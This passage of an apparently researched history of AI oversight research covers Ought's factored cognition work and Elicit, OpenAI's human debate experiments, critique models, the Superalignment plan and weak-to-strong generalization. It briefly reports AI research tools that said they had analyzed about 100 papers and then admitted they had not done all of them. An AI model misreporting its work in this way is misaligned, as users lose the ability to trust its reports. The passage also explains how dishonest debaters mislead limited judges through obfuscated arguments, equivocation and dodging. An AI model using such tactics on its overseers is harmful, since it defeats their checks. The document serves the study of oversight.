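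Ten months later, Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose). Three board members with no financial interest in the new company made the decision, using an independent valuation. Two of them were Paul Christiano, whose idea Ought had tested, and Owain Evans, who had worked on the project. The board said that Elicit could now raise money and grow, and that the sale also made financial sense because of Ought's stake in the company. It did not mention factored cognition or the loss of the Future Fund.

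Most of Ought's staff moved to the new company, including Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun. William Saunders, who had led Ought's machine learning projects, went to OpenAI and worked on models that critique answers. In August 2022, Ought's staff could name only a few people elsewhere who were interested in continuing its research, among them Sam Bowman at New York University and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. The board expected Ought to do very little for several years, though Ought might resume its activities if Elicit returned a profit.

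### Elicit in 2025 and 2026

When Elicit became a company, it reported more than 200,000 monthly users and said its mission was still Ought's, to scale up good reasoning with machine learning. By the time it raised $22 million at a $100 million valuation, it reported more than 400,000. Elicit said it would expand beyond academic research because AI could reshape the global economy as early as 2027 and institutions lacked the tools to cope.

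Much of that expansion has been into the pharmaceutical industry. In June 2026, the host of *Radically Better Reasoning*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with both founders, said Elicit worked with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. These companies use it, for example, to rank possible drug targets and to justify the price of a new drug to regulators and insurers.

Elicit still relies on a form of process supervision. Its research agent writes a short program in a language the company designed, and ordinary software runs it. If the program calls for the same check on 10,000 papers, every paper gets that check. To explain why this matters, Stuhlmüller said he had recently asked several AI products to analyze about 100 papers. When he asked afterward how many they had really analyzed, they replied that they hadn't done all of them. He was comparing his own product with its competitors,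 so the story is weak evidence. Running a check on every paper also doesn't guarantee that the model judges each paper correctly.

Byun concluded from ICE that reviewing everything a model did, step by step, was an inefficient way to find mistakes, and that it became less efficient as models did more. Byun preferred independent checks, such as changing an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. Stuhlmüller joked that the founders had been "young and naive" about process supervision. He thought the reasons for it had largely held up, but considered it an open question whether people should check a system's process or find better ways of checking its output.

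Elicit's claim to be alignment work has therefore become more modest. In 2022 Ought hoped the field would learn from Elicit how to build safe systems with general intelligence. In 2026 the company was not training its own foundation models, and Stuhlmüller doubted that anyone would soon break a task such as planning a company's strategy into parts that could all be formally verified. Elicit does give paying customers a reason to want AI whose work they can check. But their satisfaction is little evidence about supervising a model that knows more than they do, because they can be satisfied with a wrong answer that nobody catches.

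### Why Ought changed course

Personnel changes are the weakest of the four explanations. Losing Saunders may have made it harder to go back to the experiments, but Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and decided what it worked on, led it through the experiments and then led the work on Elicit.

Commercial priorities explain the spin-off much better than they explain the pivot. The board said in 2023 that it wanted Elicit to be able to raise money. But in 2020, Ought had just collected $3.8 million in donations and had no investors. Nearly two years later, it was still asking its users for voluntary contributions.

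Shorter timelines also came too late to explain Ought's change of direction. Ought justified the change in November 2020 without citing any change in its forecasts. It did have better language models to work with by then, but that was a change in what AI could already do. Around the end of 2021, one founder argued that Elicit would be valuable if AI advanced rapidly, and the warning about 2027 came later still.

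The experimental results came before Ought's decision and could have caused it. They are unlikely to have convinced Ought that dividing up problems does not work, since Ought stopped using human participants but still built its product on dividing up problems. The results probably mattered because they showed how much time and labor it took to learn anything from people, just as a substitute that needed less of both was becoming available. This is an inference, since Ought never gave it as the reason.

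The change was also less abrupt than it looks, because Ought had told Open Philanthropy in 2018 that it expected to work more on applications over time. Its early plans explain why it replaced people with models and built something useful, but not why it stopped testing whether the method was safe. By 2022 Ought had ICE and had published a tutorial on how to program language models to debate and to answer questions recursively. It could have run its planned experiment on deeper trees at a fraction of the old cost, using models as judges and hiding the correct answers from them, but its list of updates includes no such experiment.

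## Debate research at OpenAI, 2018–2021

While Ought was dividing questions among dozens of participants, a group at OpenAI was working on debate, which needed only two debaters and a judge. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand iterated amplification better, and they expected the two methods to be about equally powerful in theory. Debate was much easier to try out on people. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired to run OpenAI's experiments with human debaters, explained in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that a tree of 30 subquestions takes 30 people who haven't seen the rest of the tree, whereas a debate follows a single path through it.

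### The rules of the game

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue in front of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. During training, the model plays many of these debates against itself, and a second model that imitates human judges can score most of them. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

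Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the choice of a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. It stays short because nobody lists everything relevant to the choice. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

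Lying should be harder than refuting a lie because the liar has to defend whichever part of the argument the opponent attacks, and each new lie has to fit the surrounding facts. Irving and his coauthors built a website where two people argued about whether a photo showed a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who couldn't see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice said a spot was the cat's green eye, Bob might claim it was a blade of grass, and Alice could then ask why there was no green just above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when both players knew the game, but they had only played it informally.

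The researchers also gave reasons why the honest debater might lose. Judges may cling to what they already believe, or fail to follow arguments about unfamiliar concepts. If both debaters become honest during training, they could forget how to refute a liar. The researchers also admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous."

### What a limited judge could decide

In the main theoretical result, a computer program takes the place of the human judge. The program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, such a program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI system proposes solutions, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each added round of objection and reply lets it settle harder questions. With enough rounds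 and perfect play on both sides, it can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are really eight. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows that the first number is wrong and challenges it. Alice now claims three primes from 1 to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second number. Eventually Alice has to claim that some particular number is prime, perhaps 9, and the judge can check that by dividing it by 3. For a range up to a billion, about 30 challenges are enough, and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number.

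The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can count the primes in both halves and always challenge the one with the wrong count. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The digit experiment

The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were two search programs that could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

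| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can change its claim | Honest wins when the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is a demanding test because the liar got credit for an image if any of the nine wrong digits could beat the right one. The liar won about a quarter of the six-pixel games when it could adjust its claim to fit the pixels already revealed, but only about a ninth when it had to choose a digit in advance.

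Neither debater could falsify a pixel, though, and both could search thousands of possible continuations of the debate, using the judge to evaluate them. The experiment therefore showed that honesty has an advantage when the evidence is beyond dispute and both sides play very well, neither of which is guaranteed in debates in ordinary language.

### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang tested debate with human debaters and judges. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano et al., 2020) compares the problem to hiring a physicist. If the employer knows no physics and pays for answers that look good, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong ones. Rules that got honest answers out of such an expert might also work for training an AI system.

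At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these judgments statistically with those of people who had seen no debate, or only a single explanation. The team worried that the workers were rushing, but debates still didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters.

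The team then set a higher and simpler standard, which required judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate. If honesty had a real advantage, a few debates would show whether the rules were close to that standard, and the team could revise them quickly.

Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed.

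The dishonest debaters often won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones to take control of the conversation. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the result would change if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way, making claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer.

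### Cross-examination and other new rules

The team revised the rules after each kind of failure, making some of the changes below in 2019 and others in 2020.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from weak points | Both sides state separate claims, and the next round concerns only one disputed claim |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | The opponent can challenge whether the claims support the answer |
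| Using the same phrase in two senses | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Claiming 99.99% confidence when 98% is justified | Scores depend on the accuracy of the stated probabilities |

The payment rule relies on what the debaters themselves know. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can spend points several times to reach it, then win them back by exposing it. A dishonest debater who spends points attacking a sound argument never recovers them.

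Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases," so water spills over the side of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water as it sinks lower, but this doesn't show that the tub will overflow. The tub would overflow if the ice and air together displaced more water, but they don't. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. With only 250 characters for an argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the switch to the judge.

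Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to commit to one meaning. The system saves a copy of each debater as it makes each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose its answer to suit that dispute. The honest debater then attacks the step from displacement to overflow if the answer is "only the ice," or the claim that displacement increased if the answer is "ice and air." If the copy gives different answers each time, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

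Human debaters can't be copied this way as AI systems can, so the team had them go back to an earlier round whenever a cross-examination answer surprised the opponent. It also designed a version in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds would answer. In theory, cross-examination extended debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class of problems. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it also seemed to help in practice.

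The team did not publish how often judges chose correctly under the new rules, so outsiders can't tell how close the rate came to 90%. Barnes told Filan that even "experiments" was a slightly strong word for her work, which was watching people play strategically and changing the rules in response. The team also looked for questions on which debate should have worked but didn't. That is a good way to find flaws, but it provides little evidence of how often debate would fail on ordinary questions.

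### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. When she switched to the honest side, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't say which step was mistaken.

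In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described this as a general strategy for dishonest debaters. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody had found. The question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does and cites a mathematical test that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says it doesn't and makes two separate claims in support, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it.

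At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater has to guess which unless they know roughly where a factor is. They face the same problem each time the dishonest debater splits the ranges again. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, Bob always knew which half was wrong, so he could trace the lie to a single number.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly guessing fails. Suppose that 10 rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and the judge can check only one. An honest debater who guesses at every split has a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of reaching the false claim. For even a 50% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 512 claims, and debate was supposed to make checking that much of an argument unnecessary. Ten more rounds of splitting would bring the total to about a million claims.

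The judge can't take an honest debater's word that "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, since almost all the steps in the flawed one are true too. The judge will therefore reject sound arguments if vague objections are accepted, and accept flawed arguments if they aren't.

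Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. They worried more that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. The dishonest debater starts with a plausible related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the final answer is wrong. They assert both the claim and that it supports the answer, then defend each assertion the same way. After many repetitions, the remaining errors are small and scattered.

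Honest arguments about physics could also become very long. One example already contained about 30 claims when only partly expanded, and the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether something was almost 100% or 96% likely. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and the researchers thought it was unreasonable to expect that.

The evidence for the problem was mostly a set of examples. A reader of the post asked whether the team had shown the dishonest arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and learned that it had not done so systematically. Such a test matters because an expert who saw the flaw immediately would also defeat the strategy. Barnes told Filan that she was pessimistic herself, but that the team had not established the problem firmly enough that others should necessarily believe it.

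### Conclusions and the next proposal

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. They had hoped that debaters could justify arguments far too long for anyone to write out by showing the judge only the parts that mattered. They now thought that when debaters had limited computing power, a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw it contained. The argument would have to be fairly short, or so robust that it failed only if many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments, and that iterated amplification had the same weakness.

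They saw two possible ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find the flaws. Prover–estimator debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2025, takes roughly this approach. Or they could find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without justifying it step by step in a debate.

Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about the second option, under the name "learning the prior." It addresses the problem that experts often know things from experience and can't give a complete argument for them. A physicist may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy because the last hundred problems like it did. To defend that judgment in a debate, the physicist would have to go back over all hundred.

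Barnes explained the proposal to Filan with photos of dogs. If every husky in the training photos is standing in snow, a model may learn to call any dog in snow a husky. Under the proposal, researchers would search for written instructions that let people who know nothing about breeds label the training photos correctly, and would ask those people how plausible the instructions were. "Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" would score better than "huskies are pictures with a lot of snow." People would then use the best instructions to label new photos, and the model would learn from those labels. For harder subjects, the instructions would be far too long for one person to read, so people would need help from something like debate to assess them. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

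### The departures

Irving left OpenAI first, apparently around the end of 2019, for DeepMind. Barnes and colleagues listed him among the four main researchers on the 2019 experiments, but a year later Barnes and Christiano thanked him only for comments and conversations.

On December 29, 2020, six days after the post on obfuscated arguments, OpenAI announced the departure of Dario Amodei, its vice president of research and the third author of the original debate paper. He and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and soon began oversight research there.

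Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. In an interview Filan published that April, Barnes described him as a former colleague who was starting his own research organization, which became the Alignment Research Center. Barnes was still at OpenAI but no longer worked on debate. She later joined Christiano's organization and led its work on evaluating AI models.

### Why the human experiments stopped

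The experiments continued for about a year after Irving left, and in August 2020 the team was still inviting outsiders to try to break its rules, so his departure did not end them. The founding of Anthropic is an even weaker explanation for why they ended. Neither report on the human experiments lists Amodei among the researchers, and his departure became public only after the second report was published. His colleagues probably knew earlier, but nothing in their accounts connects his departure to the debate work.

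The obfuscated arguments problem fits the timing much better. Barnes and colleagues had written in advance that a negative result would ideally be a clearly described problem showing why debate could not work for some class of questions. Barnes and Christiano reported something close to that in December 2020, while both were still at OpenAI. Barnes told Filan that the team had fixed several earlier problems by changing the rules, but this one needed a completely different approach. Barnes and Christiano also wrote that learning the prior was probably better suited to machine learning experiments or theory than to experiments with people. This is the closest either came to giving a reason for stopping, and it was a reason to stop using human debaters rather than to give up on debate.

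The researchers might have moved to language models even if the physics debates had gone well. In October 2020, two months before the post, Christiano was recruiting engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3. The human debaters, like Ought's participants, were substitutes for AI systems, and a better language model made them less necessary.

Christiano's departure came too late to explain the negative conclusion, but it may help explain why OpenAI did not run another round of human debates. Barnes told Filan that she no longer worked on debate, but did not say why she had stopped. Neither report states that the experiments were over or mentions staffing, commercial priorities or timelines. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at OpenAI decided to end the work or whether the people doing it moved on.

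Irving did not think debate had failed. When Filan (2022) asked him in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* what had happened to it, he answered, "I'm still doing that stuff." At DeepMind he was working on parts that a full system would need, such as models that support their answers with quotations, but he said that he still hadn't built the whole system and that most of the major uncertainties remained. He had changed his mind about one part of the 2018 design, in which the judge listened in silence until the end. He now thought judges needed to be able to ask questions and say what they currently believed, so that the debaters could correct a misunderstanding before it decided the outcome.

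## OpenAI builds the Superalignment team, 2021–2023

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, around the time Christiano left, and became its head of alignment. He had spent the previous four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, according to *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP. In recursive reward modeling, people train a model on a task they can judge, use that model to help them judge a harder task, and repeat. Like debate, it gives the human judge help from AI, but it doesn't need two systems to argue with each other. By the time Leike joined OpenAI, language models could provide some of that help.

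### Summarizing novels

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team, and Ouyang had worked on the physics debates. People have to read a novel to properly judge a summary of it, and the researchers estimated that paying them to read the novels would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method.

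They used a tree of summaries instead. A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each section. It then summarized groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, until one summary covered the whole book. Paid labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained the model on both. Labelers judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. Near the top, that text was a set of the model's own summaries, so labelers could miss errors made lower down.

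For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, they were significantly worse than the human summaries, and many read like lists of events.

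Some mistakes came from dividing up the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know that and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about missing themes that build up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had run into the same difficulty with the review of the avant-garde film.

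Training on the upper levels of the tree helped less than the researchers had hoped. A model trained only on the first group of sections in each book and the summary combining them did about as well as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The method also avoided the hard task in factored cognition of working out how to split an unfamiliar problem, because a fixed program divided the books. Wu and colleagues, citing Ought, wrote that it was still an open question how many natural tasks people could divide this way.

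### Models that criticize answers

In the next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about short texts and to point out flaws in the answers to help people evaluate them. Saunders, formerly of Ought, and his colleagues wrote that the earlier experiments with human debaters had produced generally mixed results.

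In one of their examples, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words reveal that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's answer is that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. A useful criticism is that the answer should mention the video game.

In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could find in each answer. The answers came from the model, from people answering honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws overall and took little extra time.

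| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid (misleading answers) | 73% | 71% |

The hidden flaws provide the best evidence because the researchers knew which flaw to look for, and labelers found it more often with the model's help. The difference of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise in the total number of flaws reported would be less convincing, since labelers might accept weak criticisms simply because the model suggests them.

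Labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task was also easy enough for a person to judge in about 10 minutes, so the experiment could not show whether critics would help with work that people can't judge at all. Nobody defended the answers against criticism, as the other side could have done in a debate. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading criticism of a good answer might look just like a fair criticism of a bad one.

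### What a model can detect and what it will say

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could explain the flaws it could detect. They had it write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it criticized each answer, and a person judged whether the criticism was valid and how serious the flaw was. For artificial tasks such as addition, a program made that judgment. If the model's estimates led to better choices than its criticisms did, it was detecting flaws it hadn't explained.

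This was the case for summaries and for one type of logic puzzle. For addition and reading comprehension, the criticisms led to better choices. On summaries, larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them stayed about the same.

This kind of gap would be dangerous in a model that writes code, because the model might detect that a module was unsafe without being able to explain why to the reviewer. But the gap doesn't show that the model was concealing anything. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and predict flaws because that labeler's answers often had them, without having found a particular one.

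### The case for automated alignment research

While the work on critics was under way, Leike was making a more ambitious proposal. Leike, in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, his blog, argued in March 2022 that researchers should aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. He, John Schulman and Jeff Wu made this the long-term goal of the company's alignment work in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which came out that August. The argument depends on five premises:

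1. People may be unable to solve alignment permanently by themselves. OpenAI knew of no method that would keep working however capable AI became, and Leike thought one might be beyond human ability.
2. They only have to get the process started. If they build a system that does alignment research better than they do, it can help align its successor, which can help align the next.
3. The system needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so it should be easier to align than a general or superhuman one. Language models already contain a lot of information about human values, don't pursue goals of their own by default, and could do the work without unrestricted internet access.
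4. Evaluating research is much easier than producing it. People could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and pick the best.
5. Computing power can replace scarce researchers. Leike believed that the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them.

If AI systems do 99% of the work and people can keep up with the remaining 1%, the same number of people can produce up to 100 times as much research. At 99.9%, the limit is 1,000 times.

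OpenAI's evidence that people could evaluate such research came mostly from much simpler tasks, including those in the book-summary and critique experiments. Two months before the plan appeared, Saunders and colleagues had acknowledged, as a limitation of their own work, that evaluating an answer is not always easier than generating one. Judging a plan to stop climate change, for instance, may require answering economic questions that are just as hard. Leike argued that if people can't recognize good alignment research, they will have the same trouble with research by other people. That is true, but an AI system could produce far more work than any group of people, and some of it might look good only because training had rewarded the system for impressing evaluators.

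### Trusting the automated researcher

The main objection is that people would have to trust the automated researcher before it had worked out how to make AI trustworthy. OpenAI's plan acknowledged that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

Filan put the objection to Leike in more detail in July 2023. He argued that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan toward a goal, and understand very well how an AI system might deceive people. He wondered what problems would be left for a system with those abilities to solve if OpenAI could make it safe.

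Leike replied that the order in which models acquire these abilities is an empirical question. He said researchers could measure how well a model lies, or how well it copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps. He also thought the system could do small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, without pursuing any long-term goal. When Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project, Leike said people could supply the wider context and reward suggestions that looked better than their own.

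That answer has the original difficulty, because it relies on people recognizing which suggestions are good. Leike's stronger point was that the automated researcher wouldn't have to compete with commercial products. A company selling a chatbot loses customers if safety measures make the chatbot less capable, but OpenAI could accept a slower or less capable research assistant that it could check.

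Another worry was that the same system would speed up research on making AI more powerful. Leike told AXRP that if both fields benefited equally, alignment would gain more because it was smaller. This is true only if automation adds the same number of researchers to each field. Suppose alignment has 10 researchers and the other field has 100. Adding 1,000 AI researchers to each would make them nearly equal in size, but making every researcher 100 times as productive would still leave the larger field doing 10 times as much research.

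### The July 2023 announcement

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would fund the plan and set a deadline for it. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead a team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years." OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, seemed far off but "could arrive this decade."

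The team planned to train an automated alignment researcher using scalable oversight, search the model automatically for bad behavior and suspicious internal patterns, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would work and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three, which would leave it about a year to work on superintelligence.

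Much of the Superalignment team came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team, which had one group working on current models and another on problems it expected later. After ChatGPT succeeded, other teams took over the work on current models. Leike said probably more than 100 people were now doing that work. The group working on future problems became the core of Superalignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike as saying that most of the old alignment team had joined. In July the team had about 20 people.

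The biggest change was the promised computing power, which OpenAI's announcement described in two ways. Right after introducing the team, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

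Leike explained that "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount rather than a permanent share of the company's compute. If OpenAI's supply later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total. Leike also told 80,000 Hours, another podcast, that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team."

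OpenAI did not say how much compute it would provide each year, or who would decide what counted toward the 20%. Some readers took the pledge to be larger. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which could be read to include future purchases. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never received the promised compute.

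### Whether a result or a forecast created the team

Experimental results don't explain why OpenAI expanded this work in July 2023. The company cited promising "preliminary experiments" as a reason to think the problem was solvable, but didn't identify them. Its work on book summaries and critics was encouraging, but those results were one and two years old and were far from automating research. Leike told AXRP that the team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful."

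An expectation of rapid AI progress fits the Superalignment team's timing and deadline better. Leike told 80,000 Hours that many people at OpenAI expected AI to become much more capable within a few years and wanted to solve alignment well before they needed the solution. OpenAI's August 2022 alignment plan had most of the same ideas but no deadline, and OpenAI wrote then that it didn't know when its models would be able to contribute to alignment research.

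It is harder to show that the forecast had changed, because OpenAI's 2022 plan gave no date for superintelligence to compare with the 2023 estimate. OpenAI also wrote in a footnote that it was very uncertain how fast AI would develop. Leike described the four years as a middle ground between not knowing how much time there was and wanting an ambitious target that the team might meet. So the deadline partly reflected the forecast and partly served to motivate people.

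Sutskever's decision to make alignment his main research focus also gave the work a co-founder's support. ChatGPT's success had already separated long-term research from work on the product. The forecast explains the urgency, but the methods came from research Leike had been pursuing since 2021.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The idea behind the team's best-known experiment was not in the 2022 plan. Leike had wanted to avoid relying on how models behave on tasks unlike the ones people supervise, because nobody understood that behavior well. Sutskever kept asking whether they could learn to predict it, and by July 2023 OpenAI had started a team, led by Collin Burns, to find out. Leike said at the time that they had not yet proved the approach worked.

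Burns and colleagues published their results that December. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about 10 million times as much training compute as the smallest. To find the ceiling for a student trained on a small model's labels, the researchers trained another copy of the large model on the correct ones. They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

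Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0%. A high PGR doesn't always mean high accuracy. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student with a PGR of 80% would still get 16% of questions wrong.

This measure requires no human judges once the data exist, so researchers can try new ideas quickly. For the same reason, the problem suited AI agents, and Anthropic put them to work on it in 2026.

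### Results by task

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
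| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Substantial improvement, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

On the language benchmarks, the researchers changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor. This helps when the student's answer is right and the supervisor's label is wrong, but it made the results slightly worse when student and supervisor were close in size.

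For chess, the researchers trained a series of models, each a little larger than the one that labeled its data, to avoid a single large jump in size. The same approach helped only slightly on language benchmarks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. For the preference task, they first trained the student model on ChatGPT conversations without labels showing which answers people had preferred.

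The poor results on predicting preferences matter most for alignment, because RLHF uses a model that predicts preferences, called a reward model, to score an assistant's answers during training. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured only how accurately the reward model predicted preferences, and did not use it to train an assistant. Training might lead the assistant to exploit the reward model's remaining errors, so even a high PGR would not have shown that the method was safe.

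Long training could make students worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, before it had gone through the training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave this concern mathematical support. It derived limits on how well the student can do, traced them mainly to the supervisor's quality and to what the training rewards, and recommended against training the student too long on weak labels.

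### The researchers' own caveats

Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real systems. None worked consistently on every task. They also repeatedly checked their results against the correct answers while developing the methods, which can make a method look better than it is. To limit this effect, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks until the end of the project.

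The student models may also have had an advantage that a superhuman model would lack. Their training data included a great deal of human writing, probably with questions much like those on the benchmarks, so the supervisor's labels might only have had to bring out what people had already explained. With a superhuman model, the labels would have to bring out knowledge that no person had written down. The researchers tried a version of this with image models whose original training used no labels, and the student still did much better than its supervisor, though this was a single small test on image recognition.

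Another difference is that GPT-4 had not learned to imitate small language models, and larger students were less likely to repeat their supervisors' errors. A future model trained on human writing would have learned very well what people tend to get wrong, and might easily give the answer its supervisor expected. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether the results would be similar if the supervisors were people with a third-grade education and the student was the strongest available model.

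## The end of the Superalignment team, November 2023 to August 2024

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, about four weeks before Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong results. Altman was back within a week. Sutskever, who sat on the board and led the Superalignment team with Leike, had voted to remove him. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI, and the team lasted another six months.

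### The board crisis

The board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and Sutskever gave him the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Sutskever soon wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. When Altman returned, Sutskever and several other directors who had helped remove him left the board.

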